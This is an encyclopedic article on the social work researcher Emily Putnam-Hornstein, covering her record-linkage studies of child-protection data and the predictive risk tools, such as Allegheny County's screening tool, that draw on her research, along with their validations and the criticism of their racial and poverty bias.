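# Emily Putnam-Hornstein: Career, Research and Views on Predictive Models in Child Protection

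## Education, early research and the Children's Data Network

Emily Putnam-Hornstein is an American social work scholar who studies child abuse and neglect by matching government records about the same child. She is a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) and co-directs the Children's Data Network, a research group at the University of Southern California (USC). Her work is known beyond her field mainly because public agencies use it. According to the UNC School of Social Work, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and Los Angeles County in California use tools that draw on her research to help staff decide which reports of possible abuse need attention first.

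### The path of a referral

The child protection system is the set of public agencies and courts that receive reports of child abuse or neglect, investigate them and can place children in foster care. A case starts with a referral, in which someone calls a hotline and alleges that a child is being abused or neglected. Hotline staff then either send the referral on for an in-person investigation (screen it in) or close it without one (screen it out).

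Details vary by state. Her doctoral dissertation, *Do "Accidents" Happen?* (2010), which Berkeley catalogs under the surname Hornstein, describes how California investigations end in one of three findings. "Unfounded" means the evidence does not support the allegation. "Inconclusive" means some evidence points to maltreatment, but not enough to declare it. "Substantiated" means the evidence meets the standard in state law. Formal services rarely follow an unfounded or inconclusive finding. After a substantiated one, a family may receive nothing further, may receive services, or may have the child placed in foster care (removal). Only about 6 percent of the young children with a referral in her data ever entered foster care.

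### Training and the problem she took up

Putnam-Hornstein's curriculum vitae (2023) lists a bachelor's degree in psychology from Yale (2000), a master's in social work from Columbia (2005) and a doctorate in social welfare from the University of California, Berkeley (2010). Throughout her doctorate she worked as a researcher at the California Child Welfare Indicators Project, a Berkeley group that holds a copy of the state's child-protection records under an agreement with the California Department of Social Services. Counties use the project's figures to compare their performance with one another. Her dissertation committee included Barbara Needell, who ran the project, and two statisticians, Nicholas Jewell and Sophia Rabe-Hesketh.

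The dissertation starts from a gap in those records, which cover only the children someone has reported. Putnam-Hornstein used the common image of an iceberg, with the reported children as the visible tip, and set out three possibilities. Agencies may be missing most of the children in danger, investigating families and removing children without good evidence of harm, or doing both. An agency's own files cannot show which is true, because they contain nothing about children who were never referred and little about what later happened to those who were.

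To get around this, she added birth and death records. Birth records cover nearly every child, reported or not, and describe the family on the day of birth. Death records supply an outcome that does not depend on a caseworker's judgment. She counted all deaths from injury, including accidents, arguing that young children's fatal accidents often involve poor supervision and that officials cannot reliably tell an accident from an inflicted injury. She cited an earlier study that attributed 43 percent of fatal injuries before age six to inadequate supervision. The link between injury deaths and supervision is an assumption, which she listed among the study's limitations, since a child in a dangerous neighborhood may be at higher risk for reasons unrelated to the parents.

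### How record linkage works

The three sets of records shared no common identification number, so she had to work out which entries belonged to the same child, a process called record linkage. Researchers call the result linked administrative records, meaning files that agencies keep for their own purposes, matched person by person.

The records had to be cleaned before they could be matched. Clerks had typed "UNKNOWN" into the middle-name field and 999999999 into the Social Security field, and a computer would treat two children who shared either value as a match. Sex appeared as a number in one file, a letter in another and a word in the third.

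The next step is to reduce the number of comparisons. For children born in 2000, checking every birth against every child-protection record would have meant comparing about 45 billion pairs, so the software compared only pairs that had something in common, such as a date of birth, a parent's Social Security number or a name that sounds the same.

Each remaining pair then gets a score. For every field the method uses two probabilities: *m*, the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same child, and *u*, the chance that it agrees by coincidence when they do not. Agreement adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score. Disagreement adds log₂((1−*m*)/(1−*u*)), which is normally negative. Here is an invented pair, with invented probabilities:

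| Field | Birth file | Child-protection file | *m* | *u* | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First name | Sofia | Sophia | 0.90 | 0.005 | −3.3 |
| Last name | Ramirez | Ramirez | 0.95 | 0.01 | +6.6 |
| Date of birth | 14 March 2002 | 14 March 2002 | 0.95 | 0.003 | +8.3 |
| Sex | F | F | 0.98 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Mother's first name | Elena | Elena | 0.90 | 0.005 | +7.5 |

The total is about 20. A rule that demanded identical names would have thrown this pair out, while here the different spelling costs a few points and the other fields outweigh it. Agreement on sex is worth very little because half of all random pairs agree on it. (Her software, a free program called Link Plus that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrote for cancer registries, also gives partial credit for similar spellings, so it would have scored Sofia and Sophia somewhat higher.)

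The last step is to decide which pairs match. When linking births to child-protection records, Putnam-Hornstein accepted every pair that scored above 30, rejected every pair below 10 and had the ones in between checked by eye. Our invented pair would have gone to a human reviewer. Once the matching was complete, she deleted names and other identifiers from the research file.

In her dissertation, Putnam-Hornstein reported matching 98 percent of the deaths but only about 86 percent of the child-protection records. She argued that missed matches could only weaken her results, because a reported child without a match is counted in the comparison group and raises its death rate. That is mostly right, but the unmatched records were not a random sample. Substantiated referrals were more common among matched children (38 percent) than unmatched children (18 percent), so the matched group overrepresents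 serious cases. The effect is small, since including the unmatched children would lower the substantiated share only to about 35 percent.

### Injury deaths after a referral

The linked file covered 4.3 million children born in California from 1999 to 2006, more than 500,000 of whom had a referral before age five. Putnam-Hornstein used it for a birth cohort study, which follows all the children born in one place and period. She followed each child to the fifth birthday or the end of 2007, whichever came first.

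Timing matters in a study like this. A child with a first referral at age three has already survived three years without one, and those years belong in the comparison group. She handled this with a Cox regression, a standard model of the rate at which an event happens over time:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*R*(*t*) + β₂*x*₂ + … + β₁₁*x*₁₁)

Here *h*(*t*) is a child's death rate at age *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline rate at that age. *R*(*t*) is 0 until the first referral and 1 from then on. The *x* terms stand for facts from the birth record: sex, health at birth, public insurance, race, the mother's age and education, birth order and whether a father was listed. The quantity of interest is the hazard ratio, exp(β₁), which compares the death rate of children with a referral to that of otherwise similar children without one. The study did not count referrals made on or after the day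 of the fatal injury, which was when 591 of the 1,917 children who died of injuries had their first referral.

Putnam-Hornstein's *Report of Maltreatment as a Risk Factor for Injury Death*, published in *Child Maltreatment* in August 2011, presented the main result. According to its abstract, after adjustment for birth characteristics, children with an earlier referral died of intentional injuries at 5.9 times the rate of unreported children (95 percent confidence interval 4.39 to 7.81) and of unintentional injuries at twice the rate (1.71 to 2.36). An earlier referral was the strongest predictor of injury death in the model. Before the adjustment, the ratio for intentional injuries was 10.4, so birth characteristics explained much of the gap but left a large part unexplained.

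The dissertation also split the children by the most serious outcome of any referral. These are the adjusted hazard ratios, with unreported children as 1:

| Most serious outcome | All injury deaths | Intentional injury deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened out | 2.49 | 2.47 (not statistically distinguishable from 1) |
| Investigated, unfounded | 2.27 | 2.65 |
| Investigated, inconclusive | 2.05 | 2.69 |
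| Substantiated, no removal | 3.40 | 10.38 |
| Substantiated, with removal | 1.38 (not statistically distinguishable from 1) | 3.45 |

The first row matters most for her later career. Children whose referrals the hotline had screened out died of injuries at about the same rate as children whose referrals were investigated but not substantiated. She concluded that the evidence did not support screening these children out on the assumption that they were no worse off than their peers. The data support her conclusion for injury deaths overall, but there were too few intentional deaths to tell whether it holds for those alone.

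A statistician would naturally put less weight on the last row, which she read as a sign that foster care protects children. The model classed children by whether they were ever removed, and a child has to live long enough to be removed. Some of the apparent protection comes from that alone.

Physical abuse carried a far greater risk of injury death than neglect, which Putnam-Hornstein had expected to be the most dangerous because it is chronic and agencies often give it lower priority. Children with an earlier referral for physical abuse died of intentional injuries at 38 times the rate of unreported children, compared with 3 times for those referred for neglect.

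### What the death records can and cannot settle

Putnam-Hornstein concluded from the 2011 paper that a referral is evidence of real danger and not just a sign that a family is poor. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second depends on how well the model measured poverty, and its only direct measure was whether Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance for people on low incomes, had paid for the birth. The records also had no information about a mother's drug use or mental health. Some of the extra risk that the model attributed to a referral may therefore reflect hardships that birth certificates don't record.

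Of the half million children with a referral, only 396, fewer than one in a thousand, later died of an injury in the study period. Youth Today's *Maltreatment Allegations, Substantiated or Not, A Risk Factor* (2011) quoted Putnam-Hornstein as saying that "we would never be able to predict" which of these children would die. She thought it was possible to predict contact with the system, and to use the link between contact and death to direct prevention. In the same article, Richard Barth, then dean of social work at the University of Maryland, called her work "important" and a good example of using vital records without breaching privacy.

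The study only partly sorts out her three possibilities. It supports the worry about missed children, because two thirds of the 381 children who died of intentional injuries had no earlier referral of their own. Some may have had older siblings with one, but the study did not check. The count of killings may also be too low. Youth Today noted that she left out deaths recorded as sudden infant death syndrome, a diagnosis sometimes given to babies who were suffocated. The study provides much less evidence about needless investigations and removals, because the group's higher death rate is compatible with many investigations of families who posed no danger.

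### The 2002 birth cohort

Her other 2011 study, *Predictors of child protective service contact between birth and age five* (Putnam-Hornstein and Needell, 2011), followed all 531,035 children born in California in 2002 to examine which of them would be referred to child protective services. By age five, 74,182 of them, or 14 percent, had a referral. Official statistics usually count referrals one year at a time, so they don't show how many children are referred over a longer period. She later repeated the analysis with children born in 2006 and 2007 and again found a rate of about one in seven, as reported in USC School of Social Work's *Study Finds 1 in 7 California Children Suspected for Neglect or Abuse*.

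Putnam-Hornstein and Needell tested whether twelve facts from each birth record predicted a referral. Eleven did, including the mother's young age, her lack of a high school diploma, late prenatal care and the absence of an established father on the record. They then calculated how the probability of a referral changed with the number of risk factors present at birth.

That calculation is already close to a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a later event is for a child or family. Putnam-Hornstein soon began building such models with the economist Rhema Vaithianathan. The calculation also has a weakness that critics later stressed, which is that it predicts referrals, and these depend both on what happens in a home and on who is watching and inclined to call. If neighbors and nurses report poor families more readily, a model trained on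 referrals will reproduce that pattern. The death study is some evidence that referrals track real danger, but it covers only the rarest and worst outcome.

### USC and the Children's Data Network

Putnam-Hornstein joined USC as an assistant professor in 2011 and received tenure in 2016. According to the UNC School of Social Work, she published 50 peer-reviewed papers during her years at USC, more than half of them with students or postdoctoral fellows she was mentoring.

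Putnam-Hornstein's dissertation had required a long round of approvals and several weeks of file preparation for a single study. The Children's Data Network was an attempt to do that work once and keep the result. *The Children's Data Network* (Foust, Hoonhout and colleagues, 2022), the group's own history, credits the idea to First 5 LA, a Los Angeles organization that spends state cigarette-tax money on children under five. Putnam-Hornstein founded the network at USC with Jacquelyn McCroskey, a professor of child welfare. The history dates the founding to 2014, but Putnam-Hornstein's CV lists her as co-director from 2013. The opening conference began on 27 February 2014, according to its agenda, *Advancing the Science of Children's Services through Large Data* (Children's Data Network, 2014).

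More than 100 people attended, many of them from county and state agencies. "The CDN is not just about researchers in an academic setting crunching numbers," Putnam-Hornstein said in the USC School of Social Work's *Initiative Brings Cross-Discipline Leaders Together to Discuss New Children’s Data Network*. One speaker, the criminologist Denise Herz, gave a caution that applies to all of this research: administrative data can help establish who, what, where and when, but explaining why often requires other sources.

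The network's money came mostly from First 5 LA. Putnam-Hornstein's CV lists $5.3 million from it for the first six contract years and $850,000 for the seventh. The Conrad N. Hilton Foundation, which had earlier paid $125,000 for her study of teenage parents in foster care, gave $800,000 for three years and then $825,000 for three more. The Heising-Simons Foundation gave $500,000 for research on resilience among schoolchildren and $150,000 for infrastructure. The Hilton money changed the network's scope. First 5 LA focused on children up to age five, while the Hilton Foundation was interested in teenagers about to leave foster care, according to USC School of Social Work's *Foundation Support Allows Data Network to Expand*. With funding from both, the researchers could connect early childhood to adolescence.

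The group links the records on a server with no connection to any network. It uses only open-source software, so that agencies and other researchers can check and reuse the code. Foust and colleagues describe the result as the largest set of linked administrative records on children and youth in the United States. They acknowledge that the work depends entirely on good relations with the agencies that own the data, and say that they prefer to work behind the scenes. This is probably the only way to get such records, but it means that the Children's Data Network needs permission from the agencies it studies.

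The closest of these relationships was with the state. From 2017 to 2019, Putnam-Hornstein was the first researcher in residence at the California Health and Human Services Agency. The network and the agency were then using the same kind of matching to link records across the state's own programs, a project they called a record reconciliation. The first round, finished in 2018, linked the clients of eight programs in four departments, including Medi-Cal, food assistance, cash aid and child protection. Later rounds added births, deaths and hospital visits. The state had always been meant to run the system itself, and in 2022 Foust and colleagues reported that the agency's data office would take it over that year. Putnam-Hornstein had moved to UNC in July 2020 and was co-directing the network from there.

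## The collaboration with Rhema Vaithianathan and the hotline screening tools

Rhema Vaithianathan is an economist at Auckland University of Technology (AUT) in New Zealand, where she co-directs the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Putnam-Hornstein's California studies had shown that a few facts on a birth certificate help predict which children will be referred to child protection. The two worked on turning such findings into a score that an agency could use for an individual child.

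### The New Zealand model

Their first joint project used welfare records. New Zealand's government had outlined a predictive system in its White Paper for Vulnerable Children, and the team's research worked out the details, according to The Hub's government summary, *Vulnerable children*. The team's report, *Vulnerable Children* by De Haan, Dale and colleagues, lists Putnam-Hornstein among its child-protection specialists.

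*Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013) is the journal version. It covered 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families received benefits at some point between the start of the pregnancy and the child's second birthday. The model predicted whether a child would have a substantiated finding of abuse or neglect by age five. The researchers started with 224 variables and kept 132, such as the caregiver's age, the time spent on unemployment benefit and whether the caregiver's partner had a criminal record. They left out race, which had made very little difference to the model's performance.

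The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 76 percent. This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 50 percent is no better than random guessing. In the tenth of cases with the highest scores, 47.8 percent of the children had a substantiated finding by age five, compared with 1.7 percent in the lowest tenth. These two figures probably slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers calculated them on the full data, including the 70 percent they had used to fit the model.

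Even so, slightly more than half of the children in the top group had no finding. A service aimed at that group would have reached about 21 percent of all New Zealand children with a substantiated finding by age five. Vaithianathan and colleagues intended the model for prevention, such as offering home visits to new parents, and proposed it as a supplement to a proper assessment of the family.

### How Allegheny County commissioned the AFST

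Hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had an unusual advantage because they could already look up a family's history across child protection, mental health, drug treatment and other services. But reading the files of everyone named in a call could take hours, and the county could not ensure that staff used the information consistently. For example, staff might decide one case because of a father's recent arrest but overlook a similar arrest in another.

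*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) reports that the hotline screened out 52 percent of reports from April 2010 to early May 2016, and that 53 percent of the screened-out children had a new referral within two years. Reviews of cases that ended in a critical incident often found a series of earlier calls, each screened out for defensible reasons. Putnam-Hornstein's earlier work with California death records had pointed to the same problem.

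In 2014 the county invited proposals for making better use of its data. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan led the winning team, which was from AUT and included Putnam-Hornstein, Irene de Haan of the University of Auckland, Marianne Bitler of the University of California, Irvine, and Tim Maloney and Nan Jiang of AUT. The hotline was not chosen as the project's focus until mid-2015. The resulting Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) went into use in August 2016. Putnam-Hornstein wrote the first technical report, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2017), with four others.

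The county also commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley. They found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the earlier approach. The county calls this review independent, but Dare had been the ethics specialist on the New Zealand project with Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

### From the call to the score

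The score matters only for referrals that the county can choose whether to investigate. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a referral alleges abuse as the state defines it. The others, which mostly allege neglect, made up 85 percent of the referrals in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

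The screener writes down the allegation, reviews the family's history and rates the child's risk and safety before running the tool. The tool then pulls records on everyone connected with the referral, including parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. These records cover past referrals and child-protection cases, jail and courts, juvenile probation, behavioral health services and the child's birth. Race is not an input, although other inputs may be correlated with it.

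For each child, the model estimates the probability *p* that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the hotline screens the referral in. The first version used logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₖ*x*ₖ

The *x* terms are facts from the records, and the β terms are weights estimated from past referrals. The tool then converts *p* into a score from 1 to 20, with 5 percent of the children's referral records at each score. A score of 20 therefore means the child is in the riskiest 5 percent, but it does not directly give the probability of removal. Chouldechova and colleagues note that two cases scoring 19 can differ more in actual risk than a case scoring 6 and one scoring 10.

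The model predicts a child's removal from home, which is a decision by officials and a court, but the county's page describes the score as the likelihood of "harm within two years". The team chose removal because it is easy to observe, usually follows serious maltreatment and is not decided by hotline staff. Investigators never see the score, so a high score is less likely to itself cause a removal. The researchers could fit the model only to children whose referrals the hotline had screened in. Nobody knows how many of the others would have entered foster care after an investigation.

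### Protocols and overrides

The tool scores every child in the home, but only the highest score counts. What happens next depends on that score and on the children's ages. These were the rules for the second version, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool: Methodology, Version 2* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019):

| Referral | What the screener sees | Default | Share of referrals |
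| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score above 17 and at least one child aged 16 or under | A high-risk notice without a number | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides this in writing | 24% |
| Highest score below 11 and every child aged 12 or over | A low-risk notice without a number | Screen out, though staff may still investigate | 4% |
| All others | The score, on a bar from green to red | None | 72% |

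Suppose a caller reports neglect in a home with two children, a nine-year-old who scores 12 and a four-year-old who scores 18. Because the highest score is 18 and both children are under 16, the screener sees the high-risk notice instead of the scores. The referral goes to an investigator unless a supervisor gives written reasons for screening it out. If the four-year-old had scored 17, the screener would have seen that number and staff could have chosen whether to investigate.

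Using the highest score means that every additional child gives a family another chance of a high one. This probably helps explain why the high-risk rule covered 24 percent of referrals, although scores of 18 to 20 cover only 15 percent of children's records. The two conditions don't have to apply to the same child, so a 17-year-old who scores 18 can trigger the notice if there is a younger sibling at home.

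Supervisors do use their power to override the tool. The first version labeled scores of 18 and above "mandatory" screen-ins, yet Chouldechova and colleagues found that supervisors overrode nearly one in four of them, some more often than others. Staff also investigated more than a quarter of referrals at every score. This is good evidence against the fear that staff would rubber-stamp the tool's output. Because staff often depart from the scores, tests of the model's accuracy don't measure the accuracy of the county's decisions.

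### The main revisions

The first version estimated each child's chance of removal and, if the hotline screened out the current referral, the chance of another within two years. The screener saw whichever score was higher. The second version, introduced at the end of 2018, dropped the re-referral model. A high re-referral score could simply reflect frequent calls in a custody dispute, and the model added nothing to the removal model when the team checked both against hospital injuries. Referrals are also the most racially disproportionate stage of the process, so a model that predicted them tended to overrepresent Black children. Putnam-Hornstein's earlier work on predicting referrals had the same weakness.

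The inputs changed too. The first version did not use the allegation itself, which screeners relied on most. The second version included it, added birth records, and dropped records of public benefits such as food assistance. Vaithianathan and colleagues said they dropped the benefit records because the data had changed and no longer matched the data used to build the model. Critics of such models often object to this kind of data for a different reason, which is that it describes poor families in more detail than rich ones.

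The second version also replaced the original regression with LASSO, a method that penalizes large weights, setting many to zero. This version kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. The team re-estimated the model in January 2019 after another change in the available data. A third version, which Rittenhouse and colleagues describe as the most recent, followed in July 2019.

### Two validation studies

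Both of the main published validations of the AFST tested early versions of the model on referrals from before the tool went live, so their results don't show how accurate it is today.

The 2018 study began by correcting the AUC of 77 to 78 percent that the team had originally reported for the first version. The team had let siblings from the same referral end up in both the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. Siblings often enter foster care together, so this made the test too easy. The team had also used all of the data, including the test data, to choose the variables. Chouldechova and colleagues rebuilt a copy of the model with a proper split, using 32,086 records to fit it and 14,417 to test it, and the AUC fell to 74 percent. The best of the more complex methods they tried reached 80 percent.

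They also looked at what would happen if the county flagged the riskiest 25 percent of records. The copy of the original model flagged 54 percent of the children who later entered foster care and 20 percent of those who did not. About 13 percent of screened-in children entered foster care within two years. Among 1,000 such children, the model would therefore flag roughly 70 of the 130 who were later removed and about 174 of the 870 who were not, so around seven in ten flagged children would have stayed at home. Some of those investigations may still have been justified, since removal is not the only reason to visit a family.

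The study found that the copy of the original model was not calibrated by race at the top of the scale. A model is calibrated by race if children with the same score are removed at the same rate, whatever their race. Among children who scored 20, 50 percent of the Black children later entered foster care, compared with 30 percent of the White children. Relative to actual removals, the model overestimated the risk for White children. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that the tool exaggerates the danger in Black families. It doesn't settle the question, because removals are a biased benchmark if courts and caseworkers remove Black children too readily.

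The obvious remedy is to test the scores against something that child-protection staff do not decide. The researchers did this in a study published in 2020, which linked the records of 47,305 children referred between April 2010 and May 2016 to emergency visits and admissions at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They compared the 5 percent of children with the highest risk to the half with the lowest:

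| Hospital encounter | Highest-risk 5%, per 100 children | Lowest-risk 50%, per 100 children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The study used cancer as a placebo test. Maltreatment does not cause cancer, so a link between scores and cancer would suggest that the scores reflected something else, such as how often a family uses the hospital. The study found no such link.

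This is evidence that the scores track danger to children as well as the habits of officials. But the comparison favors the model because it sets the highest-scoring children against the bottom half and leaves out everyone in between. Even in the top group, about 98 in 100 children had no recorded abuse injury.

A similar check of the second version gave weaker results. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the odds of a later hospital encounter for abuse were 1.46 times as high for referrals that met the high-risk rule as for all others. The ratio was 1.23 for Black children and 1.60 for other children, so a high score was less informative about Black children. The researchers considered the cancer test passed because the odds ratio for cancer among all children was not clearly different from 1. For non-Black children, however, the cancer ratio was 1.68 (95 percent confidence interval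 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than their ratio for abuse injuries. This may be a chance result in one subgroup, but it weakens the conclusion that the tool was identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only.

None of this shows what happened once staff began using the scores, but later studies examined racial disparities and child injuries after deployment.

### Douglas County and Los Angeles

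The next hotline tool was for Douglas County, Colorado, where the researchers built a prototype in early 2017. It used fewer data sources than the AFST, drawing only on child-protection records and the public-benefits eligibility system. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, the county introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomized controlled trial. This is a stronger design than Allegheny's, where the tool went live for every referral at once, so researchers have to compare the periods before and after. The first version was live as of January 2020, according to *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, 2019), which Putnam-Hornstein co-wrote.

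In Los Angeles County, the model is used after the hotline has made its decision. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) also lists Jacquelyn McCroskey and Daniel Webster of the California Child Welfare Indicators Project among the project's investigators. From August 2021, supervisors in three offices received a flag on new investigations that the model classed as "complex-risk", so that they could give those cases more attention. A second product summarized the family's history with the agency, and a third covered apparently simple cases that the hotline had screened in. One of the pilot's aims, according to *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services, 2022), was to find patterns that lead to unnecessary investigations of Black families.

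The county announced in September 2024 that it would keep the tool permanently and extend it to three more offices. *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services, 2024) reports "significant improvements in child safety" in the pilot offices and no increase in racial disparities, but gives no figures for the improvement. The county did the analysis with Putnam-Hornstein's Children's Data Network, which helped build the model, so the analysis was not independent.

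### Hello Baby

Allegheny County's Hello Baby program goes back to the New Zealand idea of finding families who need help before anyone has reported them. The first version of its model was in use by September 2020, according to *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, 2020). The model uses birth, child-protection, homeless-service and justice records to estimate which newborns are most likely to enter foster care before age three. The county uses these estimates to offer the most intensive level of support and reserves some places for parents who ask, as Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby* reports.

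In testing, the model had an AUC of 93 percent, much higher than the AFST's. But its task is easier, because most newborns are at very low risk, while hotline referrals involve children someone is already worried about. Children the model placed in the top level of service were 5.5 times as likely as others to die or nearly die from maltreatment (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 9.0). Simpler rules, such as offering help to all poor or teenage mothers, were far worse at identifying the children at highest risk.

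The county scores families unless their parents opt out. The objection is that failing to opt out is not the same as consenting. Someone who has just given birth may overlook a notice or not understand it, and the county will then search jail and shelter records about a family that nobody has accused of anything. The argument for scoring by default is that a score leads to an offer of help that parents can refuse, and that an opt-in program would probably miss many of the families it was meant for.

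The strength of that argument depends on what happens after a family refuses. Vaithianathan and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2013, asking whether an agency that knows a family is high-risk should watch that family more closely if it turns down voluntary services. If the answer is ever yes, the offer is no longer fully voluntary.

### Which tools are in use in 2026

The AFST is still in use. In October 2026, ten years after its introduction, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described it as a current part of how staff respond to reports. Los Angeles County probably still uses its model, which it decided in 2024 to adopt permanently. The dates for Hello Baby's model and the Douglas County tool are both from 2020, too long ago to show that either is still in use.

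## Arguments for and against predictive risk models

### Putnam-Hornstein's case

Putnam-Hornstein's argument starts from the number of families that hotlines bring into the system. About seven million American children come to the attention of child-protection agencies each year, and about a third of all children go through an investigation before adulthood. In Center for Health Journalism's *Can big data help prevent child abuse and neglect?* (2019), she doubted that a third of children are in enough danger to need the system. She said that so many referrals make it hard to pick out "the signal from the noise" and find the children who do need protection. She hoped models would direct attention and resources to the small share of highest-risk referrals.

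Her case also rests on the limits of human screeners. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in the 2026 study she co-wrote, note that Allegheny County's screeners almost never learned what happened to the children in their referrals, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Before the AFST, some screeners investigated Black families far more often than White families, while others showed little or no gap. The study therefore compares the tool with the human screening it replaced rather than with an ideal of fairness.

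Putnam-Hornstein accepts that the data contain bias, as human decisions do, but thinks that models could help find and correct it. She has also warned against overselling them. She said a model is "not a crystal ball" and that she expects "slightly better decisions" from using one.

### The case against

The best-known objection comes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who called the AFST "poverty profiling" in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*. She meant that it singles people out for extra scrutiny for being poor rather than for anything they have done.

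The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained data and documents from the county and studied them with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research nonprofit. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* examines how design choices in the tool can function as policy decisions. For example, setting the high-risk threshold at 18 determines which families an investigator visits by default. The team also objected that some inputs stay with parents permanently. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) includes the team's statement that such inputs cast "permanent suspicion" on families and leave them no recourse.

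Advocates for families also reject her benchmark. Those who think the system investigates far too many families will not be satisfied by a better way of choosing which ones to investigate. Putnam-Hornstein shares their concern about how many families the system reaches, but she wants to improve how it chooses them, whereas these critics want a smaller system.

### Removal as a measure of danger

Because the AFST was trained on past removals, it will reproduce any tendency to remove some children too readily. Research cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues supports this concern. In Michigan, the economist Jason Baron and others found that calls involving Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls involving White children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

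The county accepted a similar argument when it stopped predicting re-referrals, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Removal is a stronger sign of danger than a re-referral, but the two differ only in degree.

The designers' best reply is that scores also predict harm that caseworkers do not record. Evidence for this comes from the Pittsburgh hospital study and, more recently, from a large Colorado county where Vaithianathan's group built a similar tool. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, linked the Colorado tool's scores to statewide hospital records that the developers never had. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits associated with maltreatment, and this held across racial, ethnic, gender and income groups. The researchers checked this among families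 whose scores the workers could not see, so the scores had not influenced what happened to those families.

These results show that the scores contain real information about danger, but not that they are unbiased. If past bias had added two points to every Black child's score, Black children with high scores would still end up in hospital more often than those with low scores, and the tool would still overstate the risk to all of them. Detecting such bias requires comparing children of different races who have the same score. The hospital check of the AFST's second version came closer to making this comparison, and it showed that the version's high-risk flag was less informative about Black children.

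### Public records and poverty

Eubanks wrote that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting" because it treats parents who turn to public programs as risks to their children. The county answered that receiving benefits lowered the score for nearly half of families, and that poverty did not remove its duty to make better decisions about the children reported to it. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because benefits raised the score or made no difference for more than half of families.

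That dispute is now mostly historical, because the AFST stopped using benefit records in late 2018, but the broader objection still applies to other inputs. The county's data system draws on 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health care, drug treatment and the jail, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). If two parents get the same treatment for the same addiction, one at a county-funded clinic and the other through a private doctor, only the first has a record that the tool can use.

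Disability raises the same problem. HRDAG reported that having used county mental health services for conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder contributed to a higher score. The US Department of Justice also became concerned that the tool might be singling out parents with disabilities.

The designers say such inputs make the model more accurate. They have a point. Poverty biases the records, but Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that it also causes maltreatment, so a model that ignored everything related to poverty would probably miss some children in danger. But if lack of money is part of the cause, money or practical help may be a better response than an investigation. The objection is therefore much stronger against the AFST, where a high score leads to an investigation by default, than against a program that uses scores to offer help.

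### Racial disparities

The main objection that has stopped the use of these tools is that they could widen racial gaps. Oregon stopped using one, and California dropped plans for another partly for this reason. The ACLU of Florida, summarizing the ACLU's analysis, said the AFST could lead Allegheny County to investigate Black and non-Black families at different rates. Erin Dalton of the county's Department of Human Services acknowledges that its data have biases, but told StateScoop that the tools help workers make "less biased decisions than gut alone".

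The 2026 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan is the most detailed test of Dalton's claim. It covers 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019, all of them ones the hotline could choose whether to investigate. The researchers counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child, and as White if it listed at least one White child and no Black children. They then compared the gap between the two groups before and after the AFST went live in August 2016:

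*y* = β₀ *Black* + β₁ *Post* + β₂ (*Black* × *Post*) + controls + ε

Here *y* is 1 if the hotline screened the referral in and 0 if not, *Black* marks Black referrals and *Post* marks those made after the launch. The important term is β₂, the change in the racial gap. The controls in the fuller versions include the type of allegation, who made the report, the children's ages and the time of year. These were the main results, in percentage points:

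| Outcome | Black–White gap before | Change after the AFST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screened in, no controls | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Screened in, same risk score and similar referral | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Screened in, scores of 18 to 20 only | 9.2 | −6.0 |
| Removed within three months, before and after | 3.7 | −1.9 |
| Removed within three months, with a comparison group | 3.5 | −1.7 |

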